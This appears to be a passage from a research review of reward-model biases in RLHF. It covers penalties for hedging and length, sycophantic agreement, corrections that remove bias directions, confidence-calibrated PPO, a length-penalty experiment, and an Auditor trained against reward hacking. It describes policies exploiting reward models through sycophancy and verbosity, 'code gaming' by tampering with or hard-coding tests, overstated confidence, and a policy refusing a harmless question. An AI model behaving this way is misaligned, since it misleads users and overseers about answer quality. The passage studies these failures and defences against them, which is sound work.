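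Hedging may then lower a correct answer's score, but never below a wrong answer's, and it should raise a wrong answer's score. In practice, hedging the correct answer cut the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, ranging from 9 points in DeBERTa to 31 in the smallest Skywork model. On the maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. Hedging usually lowered the scores of wrong answers too. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the direct version in at most 10% of cases on any of the four benchmarks. The one clear exception was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, a set of trivia-style questions, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time.

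The hedge adds seven words to a very short answer, so a bias against longer answers could explain part of the penalty in the newer models. A bias toward longer answers might explain why DeBERTa has the smallest penalty, although its accuracy was already near chance and had little room to fall. A test with neutral filler of the same length would have separated the effect of length from the effect of hedging.

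An earlier experiment avoids this problem by expressing confidence as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers from the original RewardBench, one better and one worse, and appended "Confidence:" and a random number on a scale from 0 to 10. When two copies of the same answer carried different numbers, the reward models favoured the copy with 7 to 10 over the copy with 0 to 3, whether the answer was the better or the worse of its pair. When the better answer carried the low number and the worse answer the high one, the models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without numbers. Removing the system prompt that explained the confidence scale weakened the bias but did not eliminate it.

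*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), which describes a software library for examining reward models, reports an apparent exception. An earlier Skywork model scored hedged wording above authoritative wording (effect size −2.08), while another reward model, ArmoRM, did the opposite (+2.40). Each figure comes from only two pairs of answers, and Nadaf recommends at least 30 for a reliable result. The effect size is the average difference in score divided by the spread of the differences, so two small but similar differences produce a large value. The ArmoRM figure agrees with Leng and colleagues, who found that the same model favours high confidence numbers. The Skywork figure is a good reason to check whether a reward model favours hedged or authoritative wording before correcting its bias, but it is very weak evidence that any reward model favours hedging in general.

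### Agreement with the user

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added "I think the answer is …" to the user's question, filling in either a right or a wrong answer. They kept only the questions for which the reward model gave the right option the highest score without the suggestion, because deferring to the user may be sensible on a question the model can't answer. The last two columns of the table give the results, which would ideally be 0% and 100%. The other columns show how many percentage points of accuracy each model gained or lost when the correct answer was padded or hedged.

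| Reward model | Effect of padding | Effect of hedging | Agrees with wrong suggestion | Agrees with right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | −9.4 | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −30.6 | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −23.1 | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −22.6 | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −27.1 | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The last column shows that DeBERTa agreed with the user's correct suggestion only 60% of the time, even though it had scored that same answer highest on every one of these questions before the user suggested it. The extra sentence evidently disturbs DeBERTa's scores in ways unrelated to deference, so its 63% agreement with wrong suggestions is hard to interpret. The 58% for AllenAI's model is clearer evidence of sycophancy, because that model almost always agreed when the user suggested the right answer.

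The two models that agree with wrong suggestions most often, DeBERTa and AllenAI's, have opposite length biases: DeBERTa has the strongest preference for padding and AllenAI's model the strongest dislike of it. A reward model's length bias is therefore a poor predictor of its sycophancy. All five models penalize hedging, regardless of the direction of their length bias. Five models, three of which share a training recipe, are too few to estimate a correlation, but they show that the three biases don't have to occur together.

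The reversal of length bias also changes how length and expressed confidence interact. If a reward model favours longer answers, a policy that deletes a hedge gains reward for confidence but loses some for length. In these tests, the newer four models penalise both padding and hedging, so deleting a hedge raises the reward on both counts.

### Removing a bias from a trained reward model

A reward model converts a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, the hidden state h, and then computes the score from it. In most current reward models this last step is linear: r = w · h + b, where w holds one weight for each number in h. Fein and colleagues correct h just before this step, which requires no retraining. They first average the hidden states of answers with some property (h⁺) and of matching answers without it (h⁻), and take the difference:

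p = (mean of h⁺ − mean of h⁻), rescaled to length 1.

For length, the two groups are the padded and the concise correct solutions. For hedging, they are the hedged and the direct answers. The researchers then subtract from every hidden state the part that lies along this direction:

h_new = h − (p · h) p.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, one for correctness (0 or 1) and one for directness (0 or 3), and the score was directness plus twice correctness. A direct wrong answer would score 3 and a hedged correct answer 2. Removing the directness number would lower the wrong answer's score to 0 and leave the correct answer's score at 2.

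On the maths problems, this correction shrank the effect of padding from 34 points to 1 in DeBERTa and from 25 to 6 in AllenAI's model, but only from 7.5 to 5.5 in Skywork-Llama-8B. DeBERTa then picked the correct solution about 46% of the time whether or not it was padded, which showed that the model could not judge the maths even without the bias. On RewardBench 2, the correction lowered the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 in DeBERTa but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 in AllenAI's model, because removing a penalty on length makes long answers score better.

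For hedging, the average accuracy loss fell from 22.6 points to about zero. The correction also revealed a difference that a blanket preference for direct wording had hidden. Before it, Skywork-Llama-8B favoured the direct version of a correct answer almost every time on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, both for questions it could answer (99.7%) and for questions it could not (98.6%). Afterwards the figures were 65% and 34%, so the model favoured directness mainly on questions it could answer.

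Neither correction greatly reduced the models' general ability to rank answers. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction and did not change after the hedging correction. Lamparth and colleagues later re-tested the length correction under best-of-N selection, and quality still rose for four of the five reward models.

The method was less reliable for stated confidence. Fein and colleagues appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether the label a reward model favoured correlated with the answer being correct. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. In the second model, the preference for high or low confidence carried information about correctness, and the correction removed that information along with the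 bias. Subtracting only half of the component kept the correlation at 0.35.

### Why the method fails for sycophancy

Fein and colleagues built a sycophancy direction in the same way, from answers that matched the user's suggestion and answers that did not. The table shows the effect of removing it, as simple averages over the four benchmarks. Harmful agreement means accepting a wrong suggestion on a question the reward model had right. Helpful agreement means accepting a right suggestion on a question it had wrong.

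| Reward model | Harmful agreement | Helpful agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67% → 64% | 44% → 29% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46% → 35% | 47% → 26% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26% → 18% | 44% → 26% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% → 50% | 82% → 28% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29% → 24% | 39% → 27% |

In every model, the correction reduced helpful agreement more than harmful agreement. In AllenAI's model, it removed most of the helpful agreement and barely changed the harmful agreement.

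A wrong answer and a right answer can match the user's suggestion equally well. If one number in the hidden state represented that match, removing it would lower the reward for both equally. With hedging, the fault is a blanket preference for direct wording, so a correction should remove that preference for right and wrong answers alike. To reduce sycophancy without losing sensible deference, a correction has to distinguish agreement with a mistaken user from agreement with a user who is right.

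A further test suggests that no single direction separates harmful from helpful agreement. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the hidden states to separate two groups of answers, and measured their performance with AUROC. The classifiers did well at separating padded from concise answers (0.84 to 1.00) and hedged from direct ones (0.81 to 1.00). Removing one direction lowered the values to 0.51 to 0.77 for length and 0.52 to 0.56 for hedging, so one direction held most of the information in each case. For harmful and helpful agreement, the values were only 0.49 to 0.77 before any removal. This comparison is somewhat unfair to sycophancy, since telling two kinds of agreement apart is harder than telling agreement from disagreement, but it is still relevant because a useful correction depends on that difference.

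### Whether removing one bias changes the others

Fein and colleagues also removed the directions for length, hedging, stated confidence and the answer's position in a list all at once, and RewardBench 2 accuracy stayed at about 69%. Their appendix reports accuracy and average scores after each removal, but not whether removing length changes the penalty for hedging, or whether removing either length or hedging changes sycophancy. Stable accuracy doesn't rule out such changes, because a reward model can still rank most answers correctly when its penalty for hedging changes.

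The algebra shows what such a side effect would depend on. Let d be the average hidden state of direct answers minus that of hedged ones. With a linear final step, direct answers lead by w · d on average. After the removal of the length direction p, the lead becomes

w · d − (w · p)(p · d).

The hedging bias therefore stays the same only if the score ignores the length direction (w · p = 0) or if direct and hedged answers do not differ along it (p · d = 0). The second condition is doubtful because hedged answers are longer. If the length direction captures those extra words, p · d is negative. In a reward model that penalises length, w · p is also negative, so the correction would reduce the penalty for hedging. In one that rewards length, w · p is positive, so the correction would increase that penalty. Researchers could easily check this prediction on the existing models.

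Some evidence suggests that directions of this kind overlap. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts from the earlier Skywork model and added each to the hidden states. The confidence and hedging directions both raised the score by similar amounts, although the concepts are near opposites. Each direction must therefore contain something besides the concept it is named after, perhaps a general feature of fluent answers. Fein and colleagues also made several directions perpendicular to one another before removing them together, which would be unnecessary if the directions did not overlap.

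### Training a policy to state its confidence more accurately

Leng and colleagues also trained policies with corrected rewards. They had found that two models trained with PPO or DPO stated high confidence on most questions, whereas the same models before that training used more of the confidence scale. They proposed two remedies that don't require knowing which answers are correct.

The first, PPO-M, changes the reward model. Leng and colleagues took answers that raters or automated judges had chosen or rejected, attached a high and a low confidence number to each, and trained an existing reward model further to minimise

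−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high)),

averaged over the pairs. This teaches the reward model to favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Ordinary PPO then uses the new reward model.

The second remedy, PPO-C, keeps the reward model and adjusts its scores during training. It strips the confidence statement from an answer, scores what is left (r̂), and compares this score with a running average of recent ones (Δ). With the stated confidence s rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the final reward is

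r = r̂ + w(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5),

where w is a constant, set to 2 in the main experiments. If the running average is 2, an answer that scores 3 earns 3.8 when it states 90% confidence and 2.4 when it states 20%. An answer that scores 1 earns 0.2 at 90% confidence and 1.6 at 20%.

The table gives ECE and AUROC for Llama3-8B when it had to answer without showing its reasoning. The control run also prompted the policy to state its confidence during training, but used the original reward model without adjustment.

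| Test | Ordinary PPO | Control | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.88 / 0.50 | 0.90 / 0.50 | 0.84 / 0.57 | 0.80 / 0.53 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.07 / 0.65 | 0.10 / 0.50 | 0.03 / 0.61 | 0.03 / 0.59 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.17 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.51 | 0.12 / 0.56 | 0.05 / 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.43 / 0.54 | 0.55 / 0.52 | 0.40 / 0.58 | 0.35 / 0.49 |
| Object counting | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.44 / 0.53 |
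| Professional knowledge | 0.41 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.38 / 0.49 | 0.33 / 0.53 |

The control run is the best evidence that a biased reward model makes a policy overconfident. When the original reward model scored the confidence statements, calibration was worse than under ordinary PPO on five of the six tests, and AUROC fell to about 0.5, so stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. The comparison between ordinary PPO and the supervised model it started from is less clear. For Llama3-8B in this setting, PPO improved ECE on four of the six tests, partly because accuracy rose, although Leng and colleagues describe PPO as worsening calibration.

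Both remedies lowered ECE on every test in the table. AUROC rose on some tests and fell on others, which suggests that the policies mainly learned to state lower confidence in general and improved less at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In Mistral-7B, a version of PPO-M for DPO raised AUROC on all six tests and lowered ECE on five, compared with ordinary DPO.

The remedies had little effect on general ability. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations, Llama3-8B scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. Raising w, the size of the PPO-C adjustment, from 0.5 to 2 lowered ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.16 to 0.05, but also lowered the score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical requests, from 14.7 to 13.7.

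Leng and colleagues did not report whether the remedies changed the length of answers or the policies' sycophancy. The results in the table could not show a change in length, because the policies had to reply with only an answer and a number, in at most 16 tokens. Sycophancy is the greater worry, since both remedies use the raters' choices or the reward model's score as the standard for a good answer. If a reward model gives agreement with a mistaken user an above-average score, PPO-C gives the policy extra reward for stating high confidence in that agreement. The policy's calibration could then improve on ordinary factual questions while it stated more confidence in sycophantic answers. None of the six tests had a user state a view, so they could not detect this.

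## A length penalty that left a model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues ran the reverse of Leng and colleagues' experiment. They penalised length during training, then measured confidence, accuracy and sycophancy in the resulting policies. None of the 30 earlier studies of bias fixes in their survey had measured confidence after training.

The penalised policies wrote shorter answers, as intended, but they also got more trivia questions wrong and stated slightly more confidence. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as bias substitution, in which the training pressure that had favoured long answers shifts to favouring confident ones. The results are good evidence that the penalty had a harmful side effect, but most of the harm is lost accuracy, which a shift towards confidence does not explain well.

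### The experiment

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that could already follow instructions. The reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five that Fein and colleagues tested, and the prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of varied requests. Lamparth and colleagues trained the policy with GRPO for 600 steps, sampling four answers of at most 256 tokens to each prompt. They subtracted a charge for length from the reward model's score:

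r_new(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens in y)/100.

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each value, using different random seeds. At λ = 8 each token subtracts 0.08 points, so 12 or 13 extra tokens cancel a one-point lead.

After training, the researchers measured answer length on 50 new UltraFeedback prompts and accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They also asked the policy 1,000 TriviaQA questions without answer options. It had to state its best guess and the probability that the guess was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the guess matched the reference answer. For sycophancy, they used 500 items from the "are you sure?" test by Sharma and colleagues. The table gives averages over the four seeds, with 95% intervals in brackets.

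| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
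| ECE | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Regressive flip rate | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |
| Overall flip rate | 0.72 | 0.67 (0.63–0.71) | 0.71 (0.67–0.75) | 0.70 (0.66–0.75) |

Training without a penalty (λ = 0) barely changed accuracy, confidence or calibration, so the changes at λ = 8 come from the penalty and not from RLHF in general. This comparison is the best feature of the experiment, but the training was fairly light. It lasted only 600 steps and adjusted a small set of added weights (LoRA), and the 256-token cap limited length in every run. Longer training without the cap might have changed the policy's confidence even at λ = 0.

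At λ = 4 the penalty only slightly more than cancelled the growth in length that training would otherwise have caused, since 188 tokens is close to the original 192. Accuracy and ECE still moved in the same direction as at λ = 8, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance with four seeds. If those changes are real, a developer could do some harm just by holding length constant.

The interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 is wide, from 0.29 to 0.52. Sampling 1,000 questions accounts for only about 3 points of uncertainty either way, so most of the width must come from differences between the four runs. The 15-point fall is an average over policies that probably lost quite different amounts of accuracy, and a new run could show a much smaller or larger fall.

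### Lost accuracy and added confidence

Mean confidence exceeded TriviaQA accuracy by 0.24 at λ = 0 and by 0.43 at λ = 8. The gap grew mainly because accuracy fell by 0.15, while mean confidence rose by only 0.04.

The fall in AUROC might seem to show a separate problem, that the policy had become worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Lamparth and colleagues point out that no rescaling of the confidence scores could repair it. But lost accuracy alone would lower AUROC by nearly as much. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the policy goes from 56 right answers to 41, and that the 15 newly wrong answers are a random selection of the formerly right ones and keep their old confidence. There are now 59 wrong answers, 44 old and 15 new. A right answer still has higher confidence than an old wrong one 72% of the time, but against a new wrong one the chance is only 50%. The new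 AUROC is

(44 × 0.72 + 15 × 0.50)/59 = 0.66,

and the measured value is 0.65. The policy may therefore have barely changed how it assigns confidence.

A well-calibrated policy would have lowered its confidence as its accuracy fell. Other models also fail to do this. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* shows that stated confidence clusters on a few high values, and that its average varies far less across tasks than accuracy does. Training rarely changes this because the model hardly ever outputs a low value that the reward could reinforce. A mean confidence of about 0.8 is then close to a default, and it would stay there if accuracy fell, whatever the reason.

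Lamparth and colleagues asked for confidence with a prompt from *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which requests a guess and a probability in the same reply. Writing "90%" takes no fewer words than writing "40%", so the length penalty does not directly favour the higher number. The small rise must be an indirect effect of what the policy learned from its other answers. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the penalised policy relies more on stated confidence to earn reward. They suggest checking whether, among answers to the same prompt, those with higher stated confidence score better once length is held constant. That would confirm that the reward model favours confidence, but not that this caused the rise from 0.80 to 0.84.

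Whether the result counts as bias substitution depends on this small but statistically significant rise in confidence. For Lamparth and colleagues, substitution requires that a fix change some bias it did not target and fail to improve true quality, which they measure here by TriviaQA accuracy. Without the rise in confidence, the same loss of accuracy would count as overcorrection, where a fix lowers quality without changing another bias. The distinction matters in practice because a developer who has overcorrected might only need a weaker penalty, while one facing substitution may also have to correct the reward for confidence.

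The figures are also slightly inconsistent. When ECE, mean confidence and accuracy all describe the same answers, ECE can't be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, because overconfident and underconfident bins can cancel out in that difference but not in ECE. At λ = 8 the difference is 0.43 and ECE is 0.41, a discrepancy slightly too large for rounding. Some replies may have contained no usable confidence number and been counted as wrong in the accuracy figure but left out of ECE. About one such reply in twenty would explain the discrepancy. Part of the lost accuracy would then come from replies that ignored the requested format or declined to answer.

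### Why accuracy may have fallen

Lamparth and colleagues take the steady MMLU score as a sign that the policy did not lose general ability. This is reasonable, but MMLU is a poor test of what a length penalty might damage. Each answer is a single letter, which can't get any shorter, and the options may help the model identify an answer it could not have produced unaided. A policy could keep its MMLU score while becoming less able to produce a name from memory, or while giving the name less often even though it still could.

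A model that refuses more often can give the right answer less often, and Lamparth and colleagues did not count refusals. They think an increase is unlikely, partly because the judge compared the guesses with reference answers, not with what the reward model favours. But such a judge will mark "I don't know" as wrong, so more refusals would look like lower accuracy. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) does check for refusals. It describes models for images and text that learned to write less from carefully selected training data, and it splits the reduction in average length into shorter answers and more frequent refusals. Shorter answers accounted for 98% to 100% of the reduction. Splitting the TriviaQA replies into right, wrong and declined would show whether the penalised policies refused more often.

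Brevity can also reduce accuracy without any loss of knowledge. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models either a neutral instruction or one such as "Answer the question briefly". The short instruction made 11 of the 17 significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. Only the instruction changed, so the models had lost no knowledge. Some of the questions were based on satirical articles or misleading forum posts, and rejecting a false premise takes more words than accepting it. Trivia questions rarely contain a false premise, so the effect would probably be smaller on TriviaQA and is unlikely to explain a 15-point fall.

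Other faults in the reward model might have contributed. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit by Wang and colleagues (2026), who rewrote answers without changing their length and compared this reward model's scores with the verdicts of a stronger judge model. The reward model favoured 10 of 17 tested attributes that the judge marked down, including invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. A policy that learned to invent specifics would get more trivia wrong. However, the runs without a penalty used the same reward model and lost no accuracy, so this explanation works only if the penalty made the policy more likely to invent details.

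### Sycophancy under the penalty

Neither flip rate changed consistently as the penalty increased. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the model was already so sycophantic that there was little room for an increase. Before training, it abandoned 65% of its right answers after a mild challenge, so a further rise might be hard to see. But at λ = 0 the policy still kept 42% of its right answers, which leaves more room than they imply, and a high starting rate could not have hidden a fall. Sampling error is at least as serious a problem, because the intervals extend about 6 points either way and could hide a moderate rise or fall.

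The user in this test also voices only mild doubt, and in Huang and Zhang's experiments a model's response to mild doubt did little to predict its response to a firm contrary opinion. The flip rates also include answers that random sampling would have changed anyway. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that shortening answers leaves sycophancy unchanged.

### Hedges as words to cut

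Lamparth and colleagues propose that hedging connects length to confidence. Hedges add words, so a length penalty discourages them, and answers without them sound more confident. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is about nine tokens long, which at λ = 8 adds a penalty of 0.72 points. Any other nine tokens would be penalized equally, but a policy under pressure to write less loses the least reward by first cutting the text that adds least to its score. This reward model lowers scores for hedging, so the policy should cut hedges before facts.

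This argument doesn't explain why stated confidence did not rise at λ = 0, where the reward model also gave hedged answers lower scores. Training for 600 steps may have been too short for those lower scores to have an effect without the length penalty. Or the policy may have dropped its hedges while the probability it stated when asked stayed the same. Lamparth and colleagues do not report how often the trained policies hedged, so neither possibility can be ruled out.

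They base the link between length and uncertainty on *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024), which describes "verbosity compensation", a tendency of models to write more than necessary when they are unsure. Zhang, Das and Zhang tested 14 models on about 2,400 questions from five datasets. Every reference answer was at most three words long, and the instructions asked for the most concise answer possible, so the researchers could count any response of more than three tokens as verbose. Llama-3-70B was verbose least often, in 14% of its responses. GPT-4o was verbose in 29% of its responses on average and in 50% of those to questions about books and film scripts.

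Verbose responses were also worse. The researchers scored each response by recall, the share of words in the reference answer that it contained. Extra words cannot lower this score, yet concise responses scored 12 points higher on average, and 20 points higher on questions about research papers. The researchers also measured uncertainty in four models and found that it rose with response length, increasing sharply at around three tokens.

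Zhang and colleagues suggest that a confident model gives one informative word a high probability of starting its answer, while an unsure model spreads probability more evenly and may start with a safe word, such as one repeated from the question. The sentence can't grammatically end there, so the response would get longer. This would explain how uncertainty can add words that don't express doubt.

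Zhang and colleagues sorted the verbose responses that were not fully correct into five types: repeating the question, listing several candidates, adding detail, adding formatting, and answering vaguely. Asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, one model replied "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when the answer was bunny costumes. Asked for the size of a dataset, another replied "It is very large". A length penalty would discourage all five types, but most of the extra words were not hedges in the usual sense, so removing them is not the same as removing "I'm not entirely sure". The results are also correlations. Hard questions may cause both long answers and wrong ones, and the study did not test whether training a model to write less changes its confidence.

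Length was still useful as a warning sign. Zhang and colleagues also tested a system that passed a question to a stronger model whenever a weaker one gave a verbose response. On the questions about research papers, 17% of the combined system's responses were verbose, compared with 64% for Mistral-7B alone and 32% for GPT-4o alone. A length penalty could remove this warning sign without reducing the model's uncertainty, so readers would see equally brief answers whether or not the model was likely to be right.

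How much readers lose when hedges are removed depends on how often models hedge. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models not asked to express uncertainty hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so hedges carried some information. But hedging separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.56, because most wrong answers contained no hedge. Deleting every hedge from such answers would therefore remove a weak signal. If the small Llama policy hedged about as rarely, there were few hedges to remove.

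Hedging can also go with shorter answers. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tested two models with an instruction to avoid definite claims and use words such as "may" and "might". Their answers became about 26% less comprehensive, even though the instruction did not ask them to leave anything out. Hosking and colleagues similarly got shorter answers from models told to sound cautious. Length alone is therefore a poor guide to how much doubt an answer expresses.

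Removing hedges does not explain the lost accuracy, because "I think it's Nouakchott" and "It's Nouakchott" are equally correct. It can make wrong answers sound more confident, but accuracy would fall only if the policy also stopped writing something that helped it find the answer.

### A similar penalty that left refusals in place

Lamparth and colleagues compare their result with an earlier one from Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, who trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters using PPO. In one version of the training, the reward included a length penalty:

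r_new = r + (1 − L/N) · σ,

where L is the length of the answer, N is 250 for dialogue, and σ is a running average of the spread of recent rewards. An answer of length 125 gains half of σ, one of length 250 gains nothing, and one of length 500 loses σ. Because σ follows the spread of the rewards, the penalty stays in proportion to them, whereas Lamparth and colleagues charged a fixed number of points per token.

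GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with those of the supervised models they had started from. Under ordinary PPO, the policies improved at first but became much worse late in training. The length penalty made training more stable, but the policies still declined towards the end. Miao and colleagues attribute this to faults that length does not reflect, such as excessive caution. In one example, the penalised policy refused to discuss a user's harmless question about why serial killers evaded capture for so long in the 1970s and 1980s.

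Lamparth and colleagues see this as another case of pressure moving to a bias that the penalty did not target, though they note that Miao and colleagues gave only examples and did not measure the effect against the unpenalised policy. The policy trained without a length penalty also refused the question about serial killers, at much greater length and with repeated advice to seek professional help, which suggests that the penalty shortened the refusal but did not cause it. In the GRPO experiment, however, the unpenalised policy was no more overconfident than the original model, so the penalty does seem to have caused the overconfidence there.

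Miao and colleagues had more success with a penalty that is not based on length. It limits how far training changes "energy loss", a measure of how much smaller the model's internal numbers become as they pass through its last layer. The policy trained this way answered the question about serial killers. On a set of general instructions, GPT-4 preferred the Llama3-8B version's answers 58% of the time and the length-penalised policy's answers 16% of the time, and the rest were ties.

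The refusals matter for the TriviaQA result even if the penalty did not create them. A refusal can be very short, so a length penalty does little to discourage it. This makes it more important to know how many of the penalised Llama policy's wrong answers were attempts to answer the question.

### Separating lost hedging from lost knowledge

The penalty may have made the policy drop its hedges, lose knowledge, or keep its knowledge but express it less often. Researchers could test these explanations by asking the policies trained at λ = 0 and λ = 8 the same trivia questions. The table shows the results each explanation predicts at λ = 8, compared with λ = 0.

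| Measurement | Only hedges lost | Knowledge lost | Knowledge kept but not expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that contain a hedge | lower | may not change | may not change |
| Claims that remain once hedges are deleted | same | more often wrong | more often wrong or missing |
| Accuracy when the question includes options | same | lower | same |
| Accuracy when the prompt asks for a full answer | same | lower | mostly restored |

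The first explanation cannot account for the existing results on its own, because accuracy fell. The results do not show how much hedging the policy also lost, or which of the other two explanations is right. Adding answer options to the TriviaQA questions would be a better test than using MMLU, because both versions would then cover the same facts. Options can also help a model that has partly forgotten a fact, so the result would need to be read alongside the one for full answers.

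For the first two rows, researchers could use two prompts from *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025). One limits the answer to a single brief sentence, and the other adds an instruction to hedge if the model is uncertain. Because both have the same limit, length alone would not explain a difference in hedging. If the penalised policy hedged normally when asked, that would suggest it could still express doubt but had stopped doing so by default. The paper also treats an answer's meaning as what it asserts without its hedges, which is how answers need to be compared for the second row.

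Repeated sampling would help explain the stated confidence. Tian and colleagues drew ten answers to each question and measured confidence as the share that agreed, which does not depend on the model's choice of words or numbers. If agreement fell along with accuracy while stated confidence stayed at 0.84, the policy's varied answers would still reflect its uncertainty, and only the stated number would be wrong. If agreement stayed high, the policy would be giving the same wrong answers consistently, a more serious form of overconfidence that is harder for a user to detect.

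None of these measurements would show that deleting hedges caused the rise in confidence. Testing that would require repeating the training with a penalty that does not count the tokens in hedges but shortens responses about as much overall. If stated confidence rose just as much, penalizing the length of hedges could not be the reason.

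## Whether sycophantic answers are longer or shorter

In the length-penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, answers got shorter but flip rates showed no consistent change. Other studies link length with sycophancy, but in opposite directions. Policies that learn to exploit a reward model can become both more sycophantic and more verbose. Among ordinary answers about personal disputes, those that side with the user tend to be shorter. These last two findings can both be true, because the first is about how training changes a policy's average behaviour and the second compares a model's answers with each other.

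### A Hacker, an Auditor and a gated reward

The evidence that sycophancy and answer length rise together comes from Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means raising the score from the reward model without giving better answers. The researchers train a defence against it in two stages.

The first stage is a contest between two networks. The Hacker is a language model that starts from a supervised version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and learns through PPO to earn high scores from a fixed reward model. The Auditor is a small classifier that tries to catch it. For each answer, the Auditor receives the reward model's hidden state h and outputs A, its estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine. Its genuine examples are answers that people preferred in an existing dataset,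 and its examples of exploitation are the Hacker's answers, including older ones that once fooled it. Apart from the usual KL penalty, the Hacker maximises

r(x, y) + λ · log A(h).

The second term is zero when the Auditor rates an answer as certainly genuine, and becomes more negative as the rating falls. With λ = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the Hacker's reward is 0.73 points lower for an answer rated 0.19 than for one rated 0.82. Training therefore pushes the Hacker towards exploits that the Auditor can't yet recognise, and the Auditor learns from them.

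In the second stage, the Auditor stays fixed and a new policy trains with PPO on a gated reward:

r_gated = r · A^γ.

Beigi and colleagues set γ to 2 for sycophancy and length. In a test on answers with similarly high rewards, the Auditor rated genuine answers 0.82 on average and exploits 0.19. An answer with a reward of 0.9 would keep 0.61 at the higher rating and 0.03 at the lower one. (The formula only makes sense for positive rewards, since multiplying a negative score by a small A would raise it.)

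Without the gate, PPO doubled the sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 72.4% on a test of whether a model keeps its correct answer when the user disagrees. In a separate task, PPO increased the average answer from 148 to 347 tokens, but ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text, rose only from 21.4 to 23.1. With the gated reward, the sycophancy rate was 38.4% and the average answer was 162 tokens, and scores for helpfulness and ROUGE-L were slightly higher than with PPO alone.

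### A defence against one exploit also reduces the other

Beigi and colleagues then used each Auditor on exploits it had not trained on. They included a third exploit, code gaming, in which a model passes a programming test by tampering with it or hard-coding the expected outputs. The table shows how well each Auditor detected sycophancy and verbosity, and how sycophantic and verbose a policy became when that Auditor gated its reward.

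| Auditor's training | AUROC, sycophancy | AUROC, length | Policy's sycophancy | Policy's length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no Auditor (PPO) | – | – | 72.4% | 347 |
| sycophancy | 0.82 | 0.77 | 38.4% | 178 |
| length | 0.75 | 0.79 | 42.1% | 162 |
| code gaming | 0.62 | 0.59 | 54.8% | 246 |

An Auditor trained only on sycophancy detected verbosity almost as well as one trained to detect it, and training on verbosity transferred to sycophancy nearly as well. Beigi and colleagues infer that sycophancy and verbosity exploit similar features in the reward model. In a two-dimensional projection of the reward model's hidden states, sycophantic and verbose answers occupied nearly the same region, while code gaming formed a separate cluster.

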